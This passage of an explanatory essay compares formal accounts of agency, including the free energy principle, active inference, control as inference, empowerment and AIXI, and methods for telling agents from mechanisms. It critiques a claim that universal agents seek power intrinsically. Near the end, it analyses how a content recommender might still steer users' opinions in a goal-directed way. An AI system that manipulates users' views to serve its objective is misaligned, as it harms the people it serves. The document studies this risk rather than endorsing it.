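4. An observer can use the most likely internal state as a label for that distribution, and call the distribution the system's belief about the outside. This requires the label to pick out a single distribution.
5. The belief is then correct by definition, so its free energy equals the surprise. The part of the motion that reduces surprise therefore also reduces free energy.

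For example, suppose that when a stone's surface is at 12 degrees, its core is most likely at 11 and the air averages 13. When the surface is warmer, the core and the air usually are too, so an observer can treat the core's temperature as a belief about the air's. As the stone warms up, this belief changes in the right direction.

Friston and colleagues call the principle almost tautological, and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which does not explain how to throw a ball. It cannot be false as mathematics, and it can be tested against observations only when someone claims that a particular kind of system satisfies its assumptions, or proposes a generative model for that system.

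The principle also gives the system preferences, but these cannot represent a goal that the system usually misses, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the principle to recognise goals. A modeller using the recipe chooses the preferences, whereas the derivation from physics defines them as the probabilities of what the system ordinarily encounters. A thermostat jammed in the off position ordinarily encounters a cold room, so by this definition it prefers cold rooms. It can depart from that preference for a while if somebody lights a fire, but it cannot usually fail to satisfy its preferences, because what usually happens determines what they are.

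### Strange particles

Some things with a blanket look more purposeful than others, so Friston and colleagues, who call these things particles, classify them by how the states of each particle influence one another.

| Kind of particle | Condition | How it appears to an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | no active states | nothing outside shows whether it infers anything |
| Active | has active states | its internal states can affect the outside |
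| Conservative | active, with negligible noise in its own states | it keeps its sensations close to what it expects, as a thermostat does |
| Strange | conservative, and its active states do not directly influence its internal states | it infers its own actions as well as the outside world, and seems to plan |

Friston and colleagues give the interior of a black hole as an example of something inert. Most large objects could count as conservative, because random fluctuations average out. A strange particle learns about its actions only through their effects on its senses, so its beliefs have to cover its own actions as well as its surroundings. Friston and colleagues reserve "apparent autonomy or agency" for strange particles.

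The table has no row for stones, and whether a stone counts as inert depends on where the modeller draws the boundaries. Heat from a stone's core warms the layer of rock just under its skin, which warms the skin and then the air. The core influences that layer directly and the air does not, so by the definitions above the layer seems to be an active state. Because the layer also warms the core directly, the stone would be active but not strange. That would put it in the same class as Friston and colleagues' thermostat, although a stone regulates nothing.

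The thermostat may even qualify as strange. Its switch changes the room's temperature, which changes the sensor's reading, which an internal part compares with 20 degrees. The switch therefore affects that part only through the sensor, as the definition requires. An observer could also read the internal part's state as a belief about the switch's position, since the two are correlated. So the pattern of influences does not distinguish planning from a reflex.

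Friston and colleagues seem to distinguish systems by how far ahead they look. They say that some particles with a short horizon respond almost by reflex, like a bacterium swimming up a chemical gradient, while others with a longer horizon show curiosity. But they deliberately leave the horizon vague, so there is no definite point in their classification where planning begins.

### Gaps in the derivation

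Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) published the first detailed mathematical criticism, *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. They gave counterexamples to the central lemma in Friston's 2013 version of the principle. They also pointed out that different papers had defined Markov blankets in non-equivalent ways, and that rewriting the system's motion as a descent on free energy needed unstated assumptions. They objected that, where the lemma does hold, it forces the system's "belief" to equal the true conditional distribution, which is too little to justify talk of inference.

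Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of the criticisms "are correct and none confound the FEP". Both sides have a point, because a counterexample refutes a lemma as written, but an extra assumption can make the lemma true for a smaller set of systems. The later derivation by Friston and colleagues adds such an assumption, ruling out certain circulating flows that would couple the internal and active states to the external and sensory ones. It also defines the belief as the true conditional distribution, which removes the gap between the two but confirms that the observer stipulates the match.

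In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley asked how many systems satisfy the assumptions. They studied some of the simplest candidates, linear systems with noise and weak coupling. The assumptions held only in a narrow range of cases, which lacked the asymmetry between perceiving and acting that is normal in living things. They also found that the argument equates the change in a system's average state with the average of its changes, though the two can differ when past interactions still affect the system.

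Markov blankets are less common than they seem, because when a system has memory, its sensor may not be a blanket even if the outside affects the inside only through that sensor. Suppose a thermostat's internal state stores the previous reading, its sensor shows the current one, and we ignore the heater's effect on the room. If the sensor reads "cold" now, the probability that the room is cold is 0.88 if the memory also holds "cold" and 0.54 if it holds "warm". The memory therefore carries information about the room that the current reading does not, which a Markov blanket would rule out.

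*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) makes the same point with two standard models of systems out of equilibrium: a pair of coupled Lorenz systems (equations known for chaotic behaviour) and a network of interacting two-state units. In both, the lack of a direct connection between inside and outside did not guarantee a blanket. This is awkward for a theory of life, because living things stay far from equilibrium, which makes them a much harder case than a stone at the same temperature as its surroundings.

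Defenders have a good answer to the memory example, which is to use the sensor's whole history as the blanket instead of its current state. If we know every reading so far, the memory tells us nothing more about the outside. Friston and colleagues' path-based version of the principle uses such histories and no longer assumes a steady state. Inside and outside are then independent given the blanket's history, because neither directly influences the other and the noise acting on each is independent.

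The newer version repairs the account of the boundary better than the account of beliefs, since it still does not follow that internal histories encode beliefs. That requires different blanket histories to go with different internal histories, so that the internal history can serve as a label. Friston and colleagues note that many possible mappings have this property when the system is nonlinear, which makes it plausible for many systems but doesn't prove it for any particular one. A jammed sensor connected to nothing would clearly lack it.

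### Whose boundary is it?

Even if these conditions hold, one can still question whether a Markov blanket is the edge of a thing or only a feature of a statistical model. Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for deciding which variables a calculation can ignore. For example, in a model where the season affects rain and rain wets the grass, anyone who knows whether it rained can ignore the season when predicting whether the grass is wet. Rain is therefore the blanket that separates the grass from the season, but it is not the surface of the grass. If the modeller adds a sprinkler that runs only in summer, the blanket must also include the sprinkler.

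Bruineberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that writers on the free energy principle slide from this use to a stronger one, in which the blanket marks the physical boundary between an agent and its environment. They call the first kind "Pearl blankets" and the second "Friston blankets". Friston blankets may exist, but they think the success of the mathematics can't establish that, and that anyone who uses them to find the limits of a mind needs further philosophical premises. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replies that the two uses lie on a continuum, and that dividing them sharply loses something valuable.

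*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) defends the principle against the related charge that it confuses a map with the territory. It argues that scientists are modelling a system that behaves as if it were itself a model of its surroundings, which is no more confused than drawing a picture of a painter at work. But distinguishing these two levels of modelling does not establish which choice of variables reveals the real boundary. Scientists still have to make that choice before looking for a blanket, and the sprinkler example shows that it can change the answer.

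*On Bayesian Mechanics* also holds that, without looking inside a system's Markov blanket, no one can meaningfully distinguish a system that performs inference from one that only looks as if it does. This is a reason for caution when judging a system by its outward behaviour. However, the distinction is still meaningful, because scientists routinely look inside systems by recording from neurons or reading a program's code.

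### A broad criterion and a narrow one

In its broad form, the criterion for agency is having internal states behind a Markov blanket. Defenders of the free energy principle have mostly stopped claiming that this criterion picks out anything special. *On Bayesian Mechanics* accepts that the principle applies to stones, on a suitable timescale, and that it cannot separate living from non-living things or conscious from unconscious ones. It presents this as an advantage, arguing that a principled line between them would bring back the idea of a vital force. The derivation by Friston and colleagues is slightly more restrictive, because a footnote limits its straightforward use to large particles in which internal states and active states each outnumber sensory states.

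The argument about a vital force is unconvincing. A working thermostat and a jammed one obey the same physics, but only the working one regulates the temperature, because their parts are connected differently. Living things could differ from stones in the same way. The free energy principle doesn't have to account for that difference, any more than the principle of least action does, but this does mean that having a Markov blanket is not a useful test of agency.

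The narrow criterion requires a system to model the consequences of its possible actions and use that model to choose an action. It would exclude stones, and it is close to what people mean by planning. Da Costa and colleagues define agency as the process of making and executing decisions, where a decision is a choice of a future course of action given what the agent has observed and done. They restrict their derivation to "precise" agents, which respond deterministically to their environments, arguing that people are large enough for classical physics to apply.

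Wilson and colleagues (2026), who include Friston, go further. They require an agent's actions to be based on its own beliefs and desires, to follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and to be traceable by an observer to those internal states. The agent's model of the world doesn't have to be accurate. They attribute an active inference agent's foolish actions to its beliefs or preferences, because it always chooses in the same way. Any system that actually performs active inference therefore counts as rational, so the hard part is finding out whether a system performs it.

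A system's behaviour alone cannot show whether it compares plans. Da Costa and colleagues claim that every reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent with some pair of prediction and preference models. Friston and colleagues cite a similar result, the complete class theorem, which says that for any given behaviour and preferences, there are prior beliefs that make the behaviour optimal. An observer who is this free to choose a system's beliefs and preferences can also supply a model for a thermostat that never compares two plans.

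Applying the narrow criterion therefore requires evidence from inside the system. Wilson and colleagues can point to the beliefs, the preferences and the score of each plan because somebody wrote them into the program as separate parts. A bacterium or a trained network has no such labelled parts, so an investigator would have to find states that track what would happen after actions the system does not take, and show that altering those states changes the system's behaviour.

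## Which of these models can be translated into one another?

Several of the models overlap enough for theorists to translate one into another, but each translation works in a particular direction, requires assumptions and loses something. Bowling and colleagues' translation of preferences into rewards requires five axioms and excludes people who cannot compare some of their options. Virgo and colleagues' translation of regulators into systems with beliefs assumes much less, but it allows the same thermostat to be interpreted as having several different sets of beliefs.

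The boldest claims about translating between models concern active inference, because its expected free energy contains parts of several other models. Expected free energy equals the expected surprise of a plan's outcomes under the agent's preferences, minus the information those outcomes should provide about hidden states. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) lists what remains of expected free energy when one ignores parts of it.

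| What one ignores | What remains | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | risk | engineers, in "KL control" |
| Ambiguity and information gain | expected utility | economists, reinforcement learning researchers |
| Preferences | information gain | statisticians designing experiments |
| Preferences, when the agent observes every state | entropy of future states | physicists, as the maximum entropy principle |

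Translating one model into another requires conditions under which the first model's whole formula picks the same actions as the second model, so deleting a term is not enough.

### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues found such conditions for reward maximisation. The agent has to know the reward of each state and the probability that each action leads to it, and it plans a finite number of steps ahead. Its preferences come from the rewards by the formula

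C(s) ∝ exp(β R(s))

where β sets how strongly the agent favours rewarding states. If two outcomes have rewards of 1 and 0, a β of 2.2 gives them preference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a β of 4.4 gives 0.988 and 0.012. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the best states. In that limit, any sequence of actions that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several sequences earn the same reward, the agent picks the one with the most varied future states.

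The standard version of active inference can still choose badly over several steps, because it scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose an agent must go left or right, then press a red or blue button to open a safe. The safe on the left opens 80% of the time, whichever button the agent presses. On the right, a screen shows red or blue at random, and the button of that colour always opens the safe. The plans "go right, then press red" and "go right, then press blue" each work only half the time, so the standard version goes left. An agent that reasons backwards from the last move sees that it can press whichever colour appears, so it goes right and always succeeds.

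Sophisticated inference, a recursive version of active inference, plans by working backwards from the last step. Da Costa and colleagues prove that it maximises reward over any finite number of steps, while the standard version is guaranteed to do so only one step ahead. When some states are hidden, both results also require exact inference, which practical programs usually approximate.

The translation loses most of what makes active inference distinctive. With a moderate β, the agent may give up some reward for information or variety, but in the limit these only decide between options with equal reward.

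### Where the two part

Suppose an agent's preferences assign probability 0.9 to a favoured outcome and 0.1 to the alternative, and the agent always sees which outcome it gets. Option A produces the two outcomes with those probabilities, while option B always produces the favoured one. The table gives the scores in nats.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log preference | −0.325 | −0.105 |
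| Entropy of the outcome | 0.325 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 0 | 0.105 |

Expected free energy is the first row with its sign reversed, minus the second row. An active inference agent picks A because A matches its preferences exactly, while an agent that maximises expected log preference picks B.

Active inference would switch to B if β were large enough. If the outcomes are worth 1 and 0, A has 0.1 less expected reward than B but 0.325 nats more entropy, so the switch happens once β is above 3.25. At that threshold, the preference probability of the favoured outcome is about 0.96.

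No utility function over these two outcomes reproduces the choice of A. A third option, which always produces the unfavoured outcome, has an expected free energy of 2.30. A is a lottery between this option and B, yet the agent strictly prefers A to both. That violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, under which mixing a worse option into B always gives something worse than B. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* claims that active inference can reproduce any reinforcement learning agent that meets the paper's assumptions, but this example shows that the reverse translation can fail.

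Defenders can cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open as well as seeking reward. But A is a poor example of exploration, because the agent already knows the odds. It learns only how A turned out, which counts as 0.325 nats of information in the formula. Matching a distribution is a sensible goal for someone who wants nine parts rice to one part fish over many meals, but it makes little sense for someone trying to avoid an electric shock.

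### Goals as evidence

Reinforcement learning has its own method of treating choice as inference, called control as inference. It adds a yes-or-no variable for whether a step was optimal and sets the probability of "yes" to e^r, where the reward r is zero or negative. The agent then infers what it probably did, given that it acted optimally. If two actions have rewards of 0 and −1, their probabilities of being optimal are 1 and 0.37, so an agent that has no other reason to prefer one takes the first with probability 0.73.

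If done carelessly, this translation leads to wishful thinking. Suppose a gamble gives 0 or −10 with equal probability and a safe option gives −1. The gamble has a 0.5 chance of being optimal and the safe option 0.37, so the gamble looks better, although its expected reward is −5. The agent has in effect assumed that it will be lucky. The usual remedy is to stop the agent from revising its beliefs about how the world responds to its actions. It then compares the expected rewards, −5 and −1, and chooses the safe option.

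Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, find that the two methods differ mainly in where they put the goal. Control as inference keeps it in the extra variable, so the agent's model of the world can stay accurate. Active inference builds it into the model by having the agent expect to observe what it prefers. As a result, active inference rewards exploration that gains information, while control as inference only encourages varied actions.

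Millidge and colleagues also give an exact translation. If an active inference agent builds its goal into its model of how hidden states cause observations, its objective becomes the same as that of control as inference with no hidden states. But the agent then no longer has an accurate model of what its sensors will register.

The sources seem to disagree about ambiguity. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues describe control as inference as minimising risk but not ambiguity. Millidge, Seth and colleagues find an ambiguity term in control as inference and none in active inference. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in assumptions and notation. Control as inference usually assumes that the agent observes every state, which makes ambiguity zero, and the term appears once some states are hidden. Active inference also penalises ambiguity, but when expected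 free energy is written in terms of information gain, the penalty is included in that term, because ambiguous observations provide less information. Da Costa and colleagues compare avoiding ambiguity to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, where it is easy to see whether they are there.

### Does curiosity follow from the free energy principle?

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that information-seeking in active inference does not follow from the free energy principle. They reject the usual argument, which is that a system that minimises free energy must expect to go on doing so, and must therefore choose plans with low expected free energy. If the usual argument is right, one principle explains both persistence and curiosity.

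The most direct way to extend variational free energy to the future is to keep the formula and average it over the observations a plan would probably produce. The result, called the "free energy of the future", is never less than expected surprise, just as variational free energy is never less than surprise. But it penalises information gain. Variational free energy already does this in the present, because its complexity term grows as beliefs move away from the prior.

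Expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the information gain. In the choice between A and B, the free energy of the future is 0.325 for A and 0.105 for B, so an agent that minimised it would pick B. The information gain is 0.325 for A and 0 for B, so expected free energy is 0 for A and 0.105 for B, and an agent that minimised that would pick A. The agent's curiosity comes from subtracting the information gain, which the free energy principle does not justify.

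Friston instead derives expected free energy from the assumption of a steady state, as an upper limit on the surprise of the agent's own future internal and active states. Millidge and colleagues find that it is normally a lower limit on the surprise of the agent's observations. For option A, for example, expected free energy is 0, while the expected surprise of the observation is 0.325. The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities.

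Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley propose a replacement that measures how far the predicted future, including its hidden states, diverges from the desired one. It keeps the information gain and becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so an agent can use one formula for perceiving and planning. Its drawback is that it removes the penalty for ambiguity. An agent using it would still pick A over B, because the outcomes in that example are fully observed.

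### Empowerment and information gain

Empowerment and expected free energy both contain the mutual information between the agent's later observations and something else. In empowerment, that something is the agent's actions. In expected free energy, as *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) puts it, it is the hidden states of the world. Written as entropies, the two are

empowerment = max over p(a) of [ H(S) − H(S | A) ]

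information gain of plan π = H(o | π) − H(o | η, π)

where S and o both stand for later observations. The shared term is therefore the entropy of later observations. Empowerment subtracts whatever uncertainty would remain if one knew the action, while information gain subtracts whatever would remain if one knew the hidden state η.

This difference can reverse an agent's choice. Suppose one room has a machine that shows red or blue at random, and another has two levers, one that always produces red and one that always produces blue. The agent sees the colour and likes both equally. Empowerment is 0 bits in the random room and 1 bit in the room with levers, so an agent that maximises empowerment goes to the levers. An active inference agent minimises expected free energy instead. Any plan that uses a lever has only one possible outcome, which gives it an expected free energy of 1 bit. The random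 machine matches the agent's even preferences exactly, which gives an expected free energy of 0, so the agent chooses the random room. Lucas and Precup's agent, which maximised plasticity, made the same kind of choice.

Da Costa and colleagues describe a preference for varied future states as keeping options open, and cite Klyubin's work on empowerment. In this example, the levers would give the agent its options.

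The two measures can still agree when information is what makes control possible, as with the arrow in Wilson and colleagues' maze.

### Does AIXI maximise empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that AIXI does. They start from Self-AIXI, the variant that predicts its own actions, and add a penalty for the divergence between that prediction, ζ, and the optimal policy, π*. They then derive

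variational empowerment = mutual information − Σ D(π* ‖ ζ)

where the sum covers the steps the agent looks ahead. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and the divergence shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that learning to act optimally maximises empowerment, and that a universal agent would therefore seek power for its own sake as well as for the sake of reward.

The conclusion does not follow. Variational empowerment is an estimate that can never exceed the mutual information, and shrinking the divergence brings the estimate up to the true value without raising that value. Suppose a robot on a grid earns a reward for staying in a corner. It learns to stay there, and the divergence goes to zero. Yet its empowerment is 1.58 bits in the corner and would be 2.32 bits in the open. Because the robot always stays put, the mutual information between its actual actions and their results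 is zero.

Earlier steps in the derivation also have problems. Hayashi and Takahashi replace AIXI's choice of the best action with a policy that gives every action some probability, and the original Self-AIXI has no penalty term. More seriously, the variational method needs a way to infer actions from their results, but they use the policy, which predicts actions from what came before.

One of Hayashi and Takahashi's own examples supports the opposite conclusion. They describe two regions with the same short-term reward, one of which leaves the agent more options, and note that an agent interested only in reward might be indifferent between them. AIXI is interested only in reward, since *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) gives its aim as maximising expected total future reward. It would choose the region with more options if it expected those options to lead to more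 reward later. This is an instrumental reason for seeking power, and Hayashi and Takahashi wanted to add an intrinsic one.

### Does the free energy principle formalise autopoiesis?

In his 2013 version of the free energy principle, Friston claimed that a system with a Markov blanket would, under his assumptions, act to preserve itself, which he called a simple form of autopoiesis. Other writers have since presented the principle as the mathematics that Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis lacked. Both are about systems that stay distinct from their surroundings. Millidge, Seth and colleagues also see active inference as close to enactive views of the mind, because it doesn't treat perceiving and acting as separate stages.

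In *Laying Down a Forking Path* (2022), Di Paolo, Beer and the philosopher Evan Thompson rejected the translation, arguing that its supporters confuse a Markov blanket with the way a living system sets itself apart from its surroundings. An autopoietic system has to produce its own boundary, but a Markov blanket can arise in any way, so a stone may have one even though no process inside the stone makes its surface.

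They also accused supporters of overlooking Maturana and Varela's distinction between a system's organisation and its structure, the parts that currently realise that organisation. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly keeps producing itself while its structure changes almost completely, whereas a steady state consists of fixed probabilities for a fixed set of variables.

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer's deepest objection is that a principle assuming an unchanging steady state cannot describe an organism's history. On the enactive view, organisms change the ways they can interact with their surroundings, which can add new variables and alter the rules by which old ones change. A child who learns to read, for example, can respond to differences between marks on paper that had no meaning for her before. Di Paolo and his colleagues also argued that an organism's surroundings help to make it what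 it is, and are more than a hidden cause of its sensations.

Defenders have a good reply to the objection about steady states, because Friston and colleagues' path-based version of the principle assigns probabilities to whole histories, and the usual history of a caterpillar can include becoming a butterfly. This does not fully answer the objection about new variables, because the modeller still has to list in advance every variable that could matter. It also leaves out production, since a stone, which produces nothing, can have a history too.

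Another reply is that autopoietic systems are just one kind of system the principle covers, and stones are another. That may be true, but anyone who gives this reply can no longer claim that the principle formalises autopoiesis.

Some translations are looser still. In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) defines an agent as something that sustains itself "autopoietically" through a balance of curiosity and empowerment, and admits that the definition has "rather weak formal grounds". The formula adds a term for prediction error to a term for empowerment, but neither measures whether the system makes its own parts or boundary, as autopoiesis requires. A program could score well on both while depending entirely on people to build and maintain it.

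### What a translation preserves

Suppose three machines make the same choices in the maze with the cheese. One compares plans by expected free energy, one compares them by expected reward, and one looks up each move in a table. An observer can translate between descriptions of the three, because the translations preserve the actions that follow each history of observations.

The criteria of agency still classify the three machines differently. All three maximise the same utility function, so any criterion based only on behaviour treats them alike. If an agent must choose by modelling the consequences of possible actions, the two machines that compare plans qualify and the table does not. If an agent must produce and maintain itself, none of them qualifies. A criterion carries over from one model to another only if the translation preserves the feature the criterion depends on, and most of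 these translations preserve only behaviour.

Translation can also move the goal across the boundary between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto place the reward in the environment, but after translation into active inference, the same goal is part of the agent's model of what it will observe. Someone who thinks an agent must have goals of its own could therefore accept one description of the same machine and reject the other.

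## Can an observer tell an agent from a mere mechanism?

Translations between models mostly preserve behaviour, and behaviour is often the only evidence an observer has. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting it. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what a system will do from its parts and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, decides what it probably believes and wants, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

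Orseau and colleagues illustrate this with a falling stone. Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. Their contrasting example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network is in one sense pure reflex, since it does not search ahead. But a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

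### Every behaviour fits some goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a system's rewards from its behaviour. A reward of zero in every state is a trivial solution, because it makes every policy optimal.

Ruling out the zero reward does not solve the problem, because different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same behavior. A mouse that turns left may want cheese and believe the cheese is on the left, or it may fear cheese and believe the cheese is on the right. Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that they know the environment and that the mouse knows it too.

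McGregor and colleagues drop that assumption and let the observer attribute any beliefs she likes to the system. Their observer knows how the system would respond to every sequence of inputs, so more data would not help her. To interpret the system, she describes an imaginary environment that receives its actions and returns sensor readings. The environment also sometimes registers a success, which the system cannot see. The system counts as rational if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success. The imaginary environment represents both the system's beliefs and its goal, and it need not resemble the real world.

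Every system has an interpretation of this kind, because the observer can suppose that success is equally likely whatever the system does, which makes any policy optimal, as with the zero reward. The observer could therefore require an interpretation in which the system's policy is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems with such an interpretation are exactly the deterministic ones.

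A policy that sometimes chooses at random amounts to a mixture of deterministic policies, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. That average can equal the best possible chance only if every policy in the mixture achieves it, so the random policy is never the only optimal one. For a deterministic policy, the observer can imagine an environment in which any departure from the policy rules out any later success. Suppose that any sensor reading may occur, and that each step brings success with probability one half as long as the system has never departed from the policy. A system that follows the policy forever is certain to succeed eventually. One that departs at the third step has had only two chances, so it succeeds with probability 0.75.

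This adds beliefs to the earlier utility function of ones and zeros. Many deterministic systems are clearly not agents, so the stricter requirement does not help an observer tell agents from mere mechanisms. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the full proofs and questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle.

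The link with determinism no longer holds if the observer assumes that the system has limited memory. In a simple version of a well-known puzzle, a driver wants to leave the motorway at the second of two identical exits, but cannot remember whether she has already passed the first. She takes the wrong exit if she always leaves and misses both if she never does. The only optimal policy that ignores the past is to choose at random by tossing a coin at each exit, which gets her to the right one a quarter of the time.

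The beliefs in these interpretations can also change without new evidence. Suppose a robot has to get a message to its owner at least once and never hears a reply. It thinks she is upstairs with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the cellar, so it calls up the stairs first. Its second call should go to the cellar. If she is upstairs, she has already heard the message, so the second call matters only if she is in the cellar. An observer who treats the second call as a fresh attempt would have to say that the robot is now certain its owner is in the cellar, although it has learned nothing about where she is.

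McGregor and colleagues prove that an interpretation that fits a system now will still fit later, provided the attributed beliefs take account of each new sensor reading and assume that the system has not yet succeeded, even if it has. They call this way of updating beliefs "value-laden filtering". The observer can get ordinary Bayesian updating back by attributing a slightly different goal, in which only the first success counts. The beliefs she attributes therefore depend on how she words the goal.

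McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out an important part of Dennett's idea. It identifies which interpretations are consistent with a system's behaviour, but Dennett thought the intentional stance was more useful for some systems than for others. An observer who wants to find agents needs a way to measure how useful the stance is for a given system.

### Goals against reflexes

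Orseau and colleagues measure it by comparing two kinds of explanation. A "device" follows a rule that links what it has just seen and done to its next action. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes an action that serves it. The observer gives each kind of explanation a probability of one half and then watches the system. By Bayes' rule,

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goal-seekers on the observer's list, and M_d is its probability averaged over all the devices.

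One experiment uses a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts to its own last move and to what is in front of it (a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons). There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about 280 trillion possible deterministic devices. An agent wants one of the four balloons and makes mistakes at an unknown rate.

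Suppose the triangle takes ten steps along a straight corridor towards the red balloon, and the other three balloons are behind it. A seeker of the red balloon with an unknown error rate would do this with probability 1/11. Red is one of four possible goals, so M_g is about 1/44, or 0.023. A device has to learn only one reaction, "keep going", but it could have had any reaction, so M_d is 0.0035. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 0.87. If the corridor turns a corner after five steps, a device needs three reactions: keep going, turn at the wall, and keep going in the new direction. M_d falls to about 0.0001, while M_g stays the same because the same goal also explains the turn. The probability that the triangle is an agent rises to 0.99.

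The table shows results for the trajectories Orseau and colleagues tested. Each figure is the negative natural logarithm of the behaviour's probability, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 means one explanation is 2.7 times as probable as the other.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
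| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Changed its goal on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

A system that goes straight to a balloon is nearly a thousand times as likely to be an agent as a device. A system that takes the long detour still looks like an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and few reflexes would have got it there.

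When the triangle changed its goal, the verdict depended on whether the observer allowed for such changes. The figure of 30.3 assumes that agents occasionally switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. If the observer assumed that agents never switch goals, the figure would be 92.1 and the triangle would look like a device. An observer can therefore miss an agent just because she did not consider its kind of goal.

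For random movement, the method gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device, but neither the device explanation nor the agent explanation fits well. Assigning a probability of one quarter to each possible move would have scored 138.6, which is better than both. The method only compares devices with agents, so it cannot show that a system is neither.

This approach avoids McGregor and colleagues' theorem by restricting the observer to four goals. Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version that allows all computable goals and devices and weights them by program length, as in AIXI. A goal that amounts to "do exactly this" is then about as long as a description of the behaviour, so it has no advantage over a device that produces the same behaviour.

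In the general version, a device can be any program, including one that contains a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore lengthens the description by at most the fixed length of the planner. With enough behaviour to explain, that addition is negligible, which makes agents and devices hard to tell apart. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would count against devices that plan. But the scheme doesn't penalise agents for planning, so everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice. This repair is sensible but somewhat arbitrary, and a different one could change the verdict in close cases.

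Kenton and colleagues object that the comparison uses only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe behaves optimally for stopping the flow of water. They also point out that if a mouse goes left or right once, its behaviour takes only one bit to describe, so no goal can make the description shorter. The objection about the rock is weaker than it looks, because an observer could apply Orseau and colleagues' method to records from several worlds, including one with a wider pipe, though she would have to know that she needed those records.

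### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues build such changes into their definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. The rock would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe.

In the example of the mouse on the icy floor, an experimenter can change how likely the mouse is to slip or where the cheese is likely to be, and see whether the mouse's choice changes. The first row of the table shows the original game.

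| Chance of slipping | Chance that cheese is on the right | Value of choosing right | Value of choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

In the third row, the ice is so slippery that the best way to get to the right is to set off to the left. A mouse that ran towards the more likely side would set off in the wrong direction. The mouse has to learn about each change, so Kenton and colleagues imagine that it plays the same game many times and that the experimenter waits until its habits have settled.

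To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter draws a causal graph of its choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable also has a "mechanism", which determines how it depends on the others. For the choice, this is the mouse's decision rule; for the position, the chance of slipping; and for getting the cheese, where the cheese tends to be. The experimenter draws an arrow from one mechanism to another if changing the first changes the second while the rest are held fixed. In this example, the decision rule has arrows from both the chance of slipping and the location of the cheese.

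So far the mouse might care about the cheese, about its position, or both. Further experiments decide between these by cutting links:

- The experimenter hands out cheese by tossing a coin, wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse no longer responds to the chance of slipping, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Nothing in the graph lies beyond getting the cheese, so that is what the mouse wants for its own sake, and it counts as the utility.
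- The experimenter carries the mouse to a random square, whatever it chose. If its decision rule no longer responds to where the cheese tends to be, it was responding because of what its choice would bring about, and the choice counts as a decision. If the rule still responds, the connection is mechanical.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, this procedure finds every decision and utility and assigns them to the right agents. One assumption is that agents choose optimally after every change, which a real mouse is unlikely to do.

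The same reasoning can reveal aims that a designer did not intend. An earlier proposal was to reward an online content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that the recommender would have no reason to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a model usually comes from data on past users. If people started to react differently to what they saw, the model's predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the recommender may therefore still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

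This approach requires the observer to run experiments and to change each mechanism in a way the system can learn about. That is easy in a simulation but often impossible elsewhere. A system that has stopped learning cannot adapt to these changes, so a trained program usually passes the test only when it is considered together with the training process that made it.

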